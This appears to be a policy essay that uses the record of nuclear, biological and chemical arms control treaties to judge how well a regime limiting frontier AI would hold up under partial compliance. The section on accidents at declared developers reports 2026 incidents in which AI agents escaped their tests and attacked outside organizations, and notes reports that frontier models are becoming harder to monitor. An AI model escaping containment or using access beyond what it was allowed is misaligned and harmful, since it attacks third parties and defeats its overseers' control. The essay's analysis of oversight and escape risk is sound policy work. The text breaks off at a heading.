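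A holdout can also do harm by making members want to leave and arm. Suppose ten members differ in how many armed states outside the regime they will tolerate. The first leaves and arms when there is one such state, the second when there are two, and so on. A single armed holdout then brings down the whole regime, because each departure triggers the next. But if the second member leaves only when there are three, the collapse stops after one departure, so a small difference in one government's tolerance can decide whether the regime survives.

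Alliances seem to have provided much of this confidence in the nuclear case. North Korea's tests directly threatened Japan and South Korea. Both could probably build nuclear weapons, but they have stayed in the treaty under American protection. Pakistan had no comparable guarantee when India tested its bomb. A regime is therefore more likely to survive a holdout if the states it threatens have some other defence.

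A holdout can also make members regret their own restraint just by expanding its arsenal, as China did while the INF Treaty was in force. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. By the time the treaty ended, officials in both Washington and Moscow saw China's freedom to build such missiles as a disadvantage of staying in.

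## What the record of past regimes shows

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no known biological attack has started a large epidemic in that time. By 2023, governments had destroyed all the chemical weapon stocks they had declared. It is much harder to say how much of this would have happened without the treaties.

### The missing comparison world

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think-tank CSIS, points out that the two best ways to test the Non-Proliferation Treaty are impossible. The ideal test would compare the actual world with an identical one in which the treaty never existed, and the next best would assign membership by lottery and count how many countries in each group sought a bomb. In practice, governments choose whether to join, and those that don't want nuclear weapons have the least reason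 to refuse.

Suppose that 80 of 100 countries never want a bomb and the other 20 do. The 80 join the treaty, the 20 stay out, and ten of the 20 start weapons programmes. The share of countries that start programmes is zero among members and 50 per cent among outsiders, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. Now suppose that ten of the 20 join under pressure from their allies, and that inspections and the threat of sanctions stop them from trying to build a bomb. Of the ten still outside, five start programmes. The treaty has prevented about five programmes, but the two rates are again zero and 50 per cent.

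Some countries fit neither description. A government may join sincerely and later lose power to people who want a bomb. Its successors may find it hard to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty then restrains the country long after it joined, whatever its original motive. Researchers can't ask governments which description fits them, because a government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to deny it.

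### Catastrophes that did not happen

Counting catastrophes directly doesn't solve the problem, because in the nuclear case there are none to count. The treaty took effect in 1970, about 25 years after the last use of a nuclear weapon, and another 56 years have passed since. If the risk of nuclear war was the same in every year of each period, the chance of the peaceful record we have is:

| Yearly risk before 1970 | Yearly risk since 1970 | Chance of no nuclear war in 81 years |
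|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 44% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 92% |

A treaty that cut the risk by nine-tenths, as in the middle row, explains the record better than a constant risk of 1 per cent, but not as well as a risk that was low all along. The absence of war is therefore decent evidence that the yearly risk wasn't 5 or 10 per cent, but almost no evidence about what the treaty did. Some philosophers think a clean record is even weaker evidence when the catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, since only survivors can look back at the record.

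Researchers mostly study things that are more common than nuclear war, such as the number of weapons programmes or armed states, and have to assume that these are linked to the risk of nuclear war. Nine armed states form 36 pairs that could fight each other, while 25 would form 300, and every extra arsenal is another place where accidents or theft could happen. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, so a slow spread might even reduce the number of wars. He may have been right about most wars, but a single failure of caution can cause a nuclear war, so a smaller number of armed states still seems much safer.

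### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had hope for the stalled test-ban talks. He replied that unless the talks succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting India, which had tested one device. At the start of 2026 there were nine, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

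The difference between the 25 nuclear-armed states that Kennedy warned of in 1963 and the nine that exist today can't measure what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, though it is often cited that way. Kennedy was describing what might happen if the test-ban talks failed, and five months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban. He was also arguing for an agreement, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The forecast may also have been wrong.

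A month before the forecast, according to an essay by Carl Robichaud in Asterisk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, although only China and Israel had done so by 1973. McNamara was fairly good at identifying countries that could build a bomb, but he and his contemporaries were worse at predicting which ones would. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to make nuclear weapons had done so. That was true of three countries, but it was a poor guide to what the next thirty countries with that ability would do.

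Alarming forecasts can also prompt action that helps prevent what they predict. The prospect of many new nuclear powers pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to work together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India's 1974 test led nuclear exporters to tighten their controls. After that test, the CIA listed ten other countries with the ability and a motive to follow. Only three more countries, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, have built nuclear weapons since then, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

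The regime did much less to limit existing arsenals. The two superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. SIPRI puts the world total at about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The number is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. All nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their forces.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

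Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most careful statistical attempt to isolate the treaty's effect. Of the 13 earlier quantitative studies it reviews, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The unit of analysis was the country-year, so Brazil in 1985, outside the treaty, and Brazil in 1999, inside it, counted as separate cases. The researchers used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify in a given year. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside it and ran a regression on the matched sample. According to CSIS, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Members were also less likely to acquire the weapons.

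Matching accounts for differences that appear in the data, but governments conceal how much they want a bomb. Suppose that among countries that look alike in the data, 33 per cent of the treaty's non-members and 6 per cent of its members secretly want one, and that in any year a fifth of those that want one are pursuing it. The rates of pursuit would then be 6.6 and 1.2 per cent, almost exactly what Fuhrmann and Lupu found, even though the treaty had no effect. That would be a large hidden difference between countries matched for their similarity. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests also suggested that only a large omitted factor could reverse the direction of their result.

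A smaller hidden difference would mean the true effect is smaller than estimated, but not zero. This seems the most likely kind of error, because governments that secretly want a bomb are probably more reluctant to join. The sixfold gap is therefore better read as a high estimate than a central one. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can also change a statistical result.

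CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but concludes that the question may be impossible to settle with this kind of data.

### Rival explanations

Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Technical difficulty explains some of this restraint, but less than people expected in the 1940s. North Korea built a bomb despite being poor and isolated, and Pakistan built one too. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to make one and haven't.

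Alliances may explain many of those choices. West Germany and Japan were on McNamara's list, and American protection made having their own bomb less necessary for both. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. Bell and Anderson (2023) credit American policy more broadly with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and warn that it is becoming less effective as rivals grow stronger, American politics becomes more polarized, and other countries see the United States as less legitimate.

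Domestic politics may also explain why some states forgo nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), argues that leaders who stake their political survival on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons programme would endanger both. Such leaders would also willingly sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their membership would be a result of their restraint rather than its cause.

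Not all of these explanations compete with the treaty, since some of these forces may have worked through it. An ally has to know about a weapons programme to stop it, and inspections help. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that sceptics who see the treaty as merely an effect of restraint have to explain away the information it produced, which governments used to justify sanctions and threats. A ministry or company that runs reactors may also press its government to stay in the treaty to keep supplies coming. Researchers who subtract everything that alliances and domestic politics explain may therefore also subtract part of the treaty's effect.

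Coe and Vaynman have argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the two superpowers colluded to restrain their own allies. This explanation fits the Cold War well, but it doesn't explain as easily why members extended the treaty indefinitely after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, object to judging the treaty only by the number of violators, because that measure counts an exposed programme as a failure but misses an undetected one. They would also credit the treaty for making violations visible. In their view, it worked in North Korea, because inspectors found the discrepancy and gave other governments credible evidence to act on. This is a fair way to judge the inspectors, who have no power to punish anyone. But for someone worried about the worst outcome, exposure helps only if it leads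 to action, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons, although the exposure did lead to the eight-year freeze.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. Inspections made secret weapons work riskier, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while it was a member under inspection. Nobody knows even roughly how many bombs were prevented by the treaty rather than by alliances or lack of interest.

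### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it comes close to showing what a ban can do on its own. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, signed in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed biological weapons under cover of vaccine and pharmaceutical work. By the 1980s the whole Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people and was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains.

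In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and more than 60 people died. When the United States asked about the outbreak the following year, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe this. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and no member did. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Two years later a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

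The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, but a smallpox outbreak from a similar leak might have kept spreading. The absence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't prove that the convention was working.

The West learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine work, such as chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and described an even larger effort, though outsiders have never confirmed some of his claims about the quantities involved. In the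 same year, Yeltsin ordered the programme to end. Russia agreed to further visits, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before foreigners had seen the main military laboratories. The United States alleges that Russia still has an offensive programme.

Inspections might have exposed some of this earlier. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined 21 possible ways to verify compliance with the convention, from satellite surveillance to sampling inside laboratories, and concluded that some would be useful. This is believable, since the visitors of 1991 became suspicious within days. But they knew where to go because of Pasechnik, and a routine inspector in 1980 would not have had that help.

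### Did the ban on biological weapons help anyway?

Defenders of the convention argue that it reduced the threat by making biological weapons illegitimate. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which cost money and limited how openly the armed forces could train with the weapons. Hidden weapons also do little to deter an enemy. No government today claims to have biological weapons or a right to them, whereas several nuclear powers display their missiles in parades. When Pasechnik defected, the ban also gave London and Washington a strong basis for demanding that Gorbachev stop the work.

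The timing weakens this argument. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before governments signed the convention, largely because his advisers saw little military use for them. A 1925 agreement already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. So the convention may have reflected a lack of interest more than it caused one, the same selection problem as in the nuclear case. The ban did not stop governments that were interested. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, South Africa ran a smaller one while it was a party, and Iraq produced anthrax and botulinum toxin after signing but before ratifying.

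The illegitimacy of the weapons probably kept some governments from starting programmes, and it helped close the Soviet one after it was exposed. Those benefits are worth having from a treaty that costs very little. But the convention didn't prevent the violation that mattered most, which lasted nearly two decades.

### Chemical stockpiles and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger verification. Members have to declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its 40,000 tonnes in 2017 and the United States finished in July 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. The other members tolerated the delay because they could see that the work was progressing.

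Inspectors could confirm that governments had destroyed what they declared, but that didn't prove the declarations were complete. Six months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Soviet-developed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

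Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange Syria's accession as the alternative. According to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026), Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and other countries destroyed everything it shipped out in 2014, during its civil war.

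Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some of its chemical weapons capability, however, and its forces later used both sarin and chlorine. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. Chlorine was especially hard to control because water treatment plants need it. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore doesn't ban having it, and no inspection of stocks could have removed it.

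OPCW inspectors compared Syria's declaration with samples and documents and compiled a list of 26 unresolved questions. They could also establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but at first they had no mandate to say who. A joint body with the United Nations identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and the following year the OPCW's members gave the organization the power to do so itself. By January 2026 its investigators had identified the perpetrators in seven cases. But inspectors could not search freely in a country whose government was hiding things from them. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever used this right.

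The penalties for Syria's chemical attacks were weak or came from outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase after the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after a chlorine attack. The convention's members waited until 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places they had been unable to reach. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative put the number at more than 70 and also reported ingredients for sarin. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), published by the Syrian state news agency, reports that a first missile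 was destroyed in November. Defence24 counts 19 of the 26 questions as still open. Russia still disputes the findings against Assad, and its ambassador told the Security Council that he had "reasonable doubts" about them (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026).

The regime did some good in Syria. Chemical attacks do harm roughly in proportion to the amount of agent and the number of attacks, so removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals reduced the maximum harm Assad could cause. It also kept those chemicals away from the Islamic State, which was capturing Syrian bases at the time and later used mustard agent it had made itself. But accession also relieved the pressure on Assad while he kept part of his chemical weapons programme. Nobody can say whether American air strikes in 2013 would have stopped the later attacks.

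### What three cases can support

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form of harm** | One weapon can destroy a city, and a war could do far more | One release of a contagious agent may be enough | Adds up from attack to attack |
| **Monitoring** | Inspection of declared material, with wider access in many countries | No routine inspection | Inspection of declared stocks and plants; a right to short-notice inspections that nobody has used |
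| **Penalty** | Sanctions and occasionally air strikes, mostly by individual governments | A complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto | Suspended rights, sanctions and air strikes |
| **Response window** | Weeks if a state already has bomb material, usually years if it starts from nothing | Possibly weeks, because a plant can grow an agent quickly | Years to remove a stockpile, hours once a commander orders an attack |

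The best-supported lesson is that monitors do well at checking what a government declares but badly at finding what it hides. Iraq's uranium program, the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat and Assad's chemical bombs involved different technologies and rules, yet the undeclared part of each stayed hidden until a war, a defector or a change of government exposed it. The failure is therefore unlikely to be specific to one treaty.

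Syria also allows an unusually clean comparison over time. The convention and the inspecting organization stayed the same after December 2024, but the new government was more willing to cooperate. Within a year and a half, inspectors had found weapons they had missed for a decade. This suggests that access mattered more than technique, although the new government had its own reasons to expose the old one and could show inspectors where to look.

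Claims about why the three regimes differed are much weaker. The biological ban may have suffered the largest violation because it had no inspectors, because its largest violator was a superpower that nobody could punish, or because biological work is easier to disguise than plutonium production. The table lists four differences among three regimes, so several explanations fit equally well, and a fourth regime could easily contradict any of them. The effect of penalties is also hard to determine. Force or the threat of it preceded Syria's accession in 2013, but sarin attacks resumed later. Libya gave up its nuclear programme after both years of sanctions and the invasion of Iraq, so either could explain its decision.

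The importance of the form of harm doesn't depend on comparing these cases. Each of Assad's attacks did limited damage and left time to respond before the next, whereas one release of smallpox could start an epidemic.

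## Which harms from AI such a regime could limit

Some harms from AI add up over many small incidents, such as frauds written with a chatbot, while others could come from a single incident, such as a system escaping its developer's control. Much of the case for limiting advanced AI rests on three harms, and partial compliance would leave a different gap in protection against each.

| Harm | What one violator can do | What partial compliance leaves open |
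|---|---|---|
| Misuse of widely available models | Publish a capable model and so supply every criminal who wants it | Anything that the best published model makes possible |
| Loss of control over a frontier system | Possibly cause the whole harm | Holdouts with frontier systems, and accidents at firms that obey the rules |
| A rival's decisive lead | Cause the whole harm if the others are far enough behind | A secret programme, which benefits from everyone else's restraint |

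### How much one developer matters

The harm from misuse seems to add up across users, so if a hundred gangs use AI models to break into computers, stopping fifty should roughly halve the damage. But a regime would mostly bind the developers who supply the models, and their restraint doesn't add up in the same way. If nine developers withhold a model that is good at finding security flaws and a tenth publishes one just as good, all the gangs can download it. If $r_i$ is the capability of the best model that developer $i$ has published, criminals have access to $\max_i r_i$, which depends only on the least restrained developer. A model that could guide an amateur through making a contagious virus would be worse still, because one user among millions might be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes".

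Loss of control means an AI system does something its developer did not intend and cannot stop. The gravest version involves a frontier system, one of the most capable in existence, and a single developer might be enough to cause it. Suppose five developers have such systems, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of disaster in a year. The chance of at least one disaster is 18 per cent. If four of them join a regime and cut their own risk to 1 per cent each, the combined chance falls to 8 per cent. But the fifth may see an opportunity to take the lead and become less careful. If its risk rises to 10 per cent, the combined chance is 14 per cent, and the regime loses about half its benefit.

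A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for a state or firm to overpower its rivals, for example by disabling their weapons or networks. This harm depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else, so restraint by the others can make it more likely. Suppose a lead of twelve months would be decisive, and a state four months behind secretly ignores a worldwide pause. If its work continues at the old pace, it catches up after four months and has a decisive lead after sixteen. A one-year pause would leave it only eight months ahead. A short pause may therefore be fairly safe even with poor monitoring, whereas a longer one requires the members to find or deter the secret programme within sixteen months. Nobody knows how long a decisive lead would be, or whether one is possible.

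### The lag of open-weight models

Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, let customers use their systems over the internet but keep the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) to themselves. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that very little can stop such a model from spreading, and that users can remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further.

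The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On its capabilities index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The group had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

The lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models*, which also used private tests, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the lag it shows would rise from four months to nearly eight.

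This lag is roughly the time available to prepare for misuse. If a closed model first shows a dangerous skill in January, people will probably be able to download an equally skilled one in about May. Software companies could use those months to fix many of the security flaws that such a model would find. Four months is much less useful against a new virus, since it leaves little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

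A limit that binds only the developers of closed models might not gain even that much. Suppose these developers stop four months short of a dangerous skill, while open-weight developers, four months behind them, continue at their old pace. The open-weight developers would reach the skill in eight months, just as they would have without the limit. The limit would also remove the warning, because no closed model would have shown the skill first.

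To postpone misuse, a limit must also slow open-weight developers. The simplest way is for them to join the regime. A limit on the frontier could also slow them indirectly if they rely on closed models, for instance by training on those models' answers. If losing that help halved their pace, they would need sixteen months to reach the dangerous skill instead of eight. Restricting their supply of chips might have a similar effect.

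Closed developers could also guard their weights better, since anyone who steals them gets the model without the lag. In a commentary on the November 2026 midterm elections, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He offers no evidence there, but a regime that relied on closed models staying closed would have to take the possibility seriously.

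The gap also varies a lot around the average. One unusually good release can close most of it in a day, and the developer can't take the release back. A government planning its defences should therefore assume it has less than four months.

### Accidents at declared developers

Monitoring for cheaters would have missed the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. About 700 AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, took part in the Hugging Face attack.

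Both companies were well known and were testing their own models, so an inspector searching for secret data centres would have found nothing wrong. IAEA safeguards similarly check whether a reactor's plutonium is still there, not whether the reactor is safe. But a reactor accident doesn't give anyone a bomb, whereas an accident with a frontier AI system could itself be the worst outcome.

The deterrence condition doesn't fit such cases well either, because it assumes someone decides to break a rule. A developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't weigh the gain against the penalty, though the threat of one may have made it more careful beforehand. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes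 com IA* (2026), she had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

The European Commission sent both companies further questions in the autumn, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, developers may notice fewer incidents just as their systems become more capable.

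A regime meant to prevent loss of control therefore needs to set safety rules for its members as well as search for cheaters. It might require developers to isolate their tests, let outsiders check the isolation, and stop a test if the isolation fails. If a regulator heavily fines developers for every incident they report, they have a reason not to look for incidents. A moderate penalty for an accident and a severe one for hiding it would give them a better incentive.

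These incidents show that agents can leave a test and attack outsiders without anyone at the developer intending it. That makes loss of control less hypothetical than it was in 2023, when sceptics could fairly say that it had hardly been observed outside experiments. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and they provide little evidence of how likely one is.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

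In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres each suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies differ too much for this. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling the materials controls the weapons, and even tiny traces of them can expose secret work. AI is essentially software with uses throughout society, and Afina and Lewis think it would be difficult or impossible to contain.

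Klyman and Piliero also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they accept one important similarity. Training an advanced model takes many specialized chips, just as making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. Few countries produce such chips, and the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power when the article appeared. The chips for a large training run also fill buildings and use a lot of electricity, so the site is hard to hide.

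Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates making a model from controlling its spread afterwards. Before and during training, a frontier model depends on physical equipment in a few places, so the nuclear comparison is reasonable. After training, the model is a file, and the closest nuclear parallel is the electronic warhead plans that investigators found in the Khan network, which anyone could have copied. But a buyer of those plans still needed uranium and a factory, whereas someone who copies a model needs far less hardware to run it than its developer needed to train it. Nuclear-style controls might therefore help against loss of control and a rival's decisive lead, where the danger starts with whoever builds the most capable system. They help much less against misuse once someone has published a model.

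Klyman and Piliero's other main objection is that no line separates civilian from harmful AI. The same system may help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. They say nuclear technology is different because reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the contrast, because commercial plants also reprocess spent fuel. Still, AI is clearly the harder case, and belongs with biotechnology in the hardest group of Vaynman and Volpe's classification. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid judging a developer's purpose, much as test-ban negotiators avoided judging the purpose of explosions by classifying them by location, but it would also restrict many harmless models.

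Afina and Lewis, who criticise the IAEA model, instead favour staged approval like that for new medicines, with audits and risk assessments before a model goes on sale. This would address accidents at declared developers better than an IAEA for AI would, but it would have come too late for the 2026 incidents, which occurred during testing.

Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their warships' weapons but agreed that the ships would not manoeuvre dangerously close to each other. They suggest that governments could notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. Rules about conduct are easier to agree on than limits on capabilities, because no state has to give one up. But they can't bind criminals or stop a system that its developer has failed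 to control.

### The rules in place in December 2026

Existing rules on frontier AI rely mostly on what developers report about themselves.

| Arrangement | Threshold | Monitoring | Penalty | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ operations (FLOP) in training, or designation by the Commission | Reports by developers, requests for information, access to models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Military systems; developers that stay out of the EU market |
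| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $10^{26}$ FLOP in training, with the main duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Smaller developers; developers that stay out of New York |
| White House accord | None | Auditors and board committees that the companies appoint | None | Everyone except six companies |
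| US–China dialogue | None | A channel for reporting incidents | None | All other governments |

The EU threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, but the developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers of such models have to address chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The act deals with misuse and loss of control but not with a rival's decisive lead. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After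 The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the duties on general-purpose models already applied.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later and also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might reveal what a developer leaves out. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, which is similar to the lesson the IAEA drew from Iraq.

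The maximum fine described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) may be too small to deter a determined developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million. If breaking a rule were worth €1 billion to that company, the fine alone would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks, and losing the European market would cost most companies far more than the fine.

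Nobody yet knows how the Commission will use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The act exempts some research, and the hacks happened during internal tests. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the hacks as failures of risk assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the act applies in these cases. If the exemption covers internal testing, the act would not apply to the stage at which the agents escaped.

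In the United States, New York's law will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Its fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers, so its main value is probably the information in these reports. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. State laws can't bind a foreign developer that does no business in the state, and Congress could override them.

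The only federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The word "will" appears only near the end, where they promise to meet regularly about standards.

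The accord has since become more specific. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports planned controls to keep models from accessing outside systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in the summer. On paper, these measures address accidents at declared developers more directly than many stricter rules would. But a company that misses the dates faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Z.ai and other Chinese developers of open-weight models also did not sign, so even perfect compliance would do little to limit misuse of published models.

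The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. statement calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

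Such a channel could be valuable if runaway agents from one country attacked the other's networks, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. The channel resembles the notification that Klyman and Piliero proposed two years earlier. But it can only carry news of incidents that a developer has noticed and reported to its government, and it doesn't limit what either country builds.

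Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments are discussing shared risks while each tries to stop the other from gaining a lead. Chip controls might slow a rival, but they also give it reason to suspect that any joint limit is meant to hold it back.

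Trump could block broader binding rules in the US. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Uuk. But Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports, and he can veto any bill. Wiblin calculates that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, and 290 in the House of Representatives, where they will have at least 250. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of a strong law, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

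## Limiting and monitoring computing power for AI

A limit on frontier AI has to be based on something inspectors can measure. Most of the detailed proposals use compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. The units are either chips or FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

Data and algorithms are as easy to copy as a finished model, but governments can count the chips that a large training run needs and block their sale. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model, though the relationship is loose.

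*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Peter Barnett et al., 2025) distinguishes limits on training, post-training (further training of a trained model) and inference (running the model). If a dangerous system already exists, a limit on training comes too late, and governments have to control who can run the system. Barnett and his co-authors add that AI also advances through better algorithms, so a halt might have to restrict algorithmic research as well.

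### The proposed ceilings

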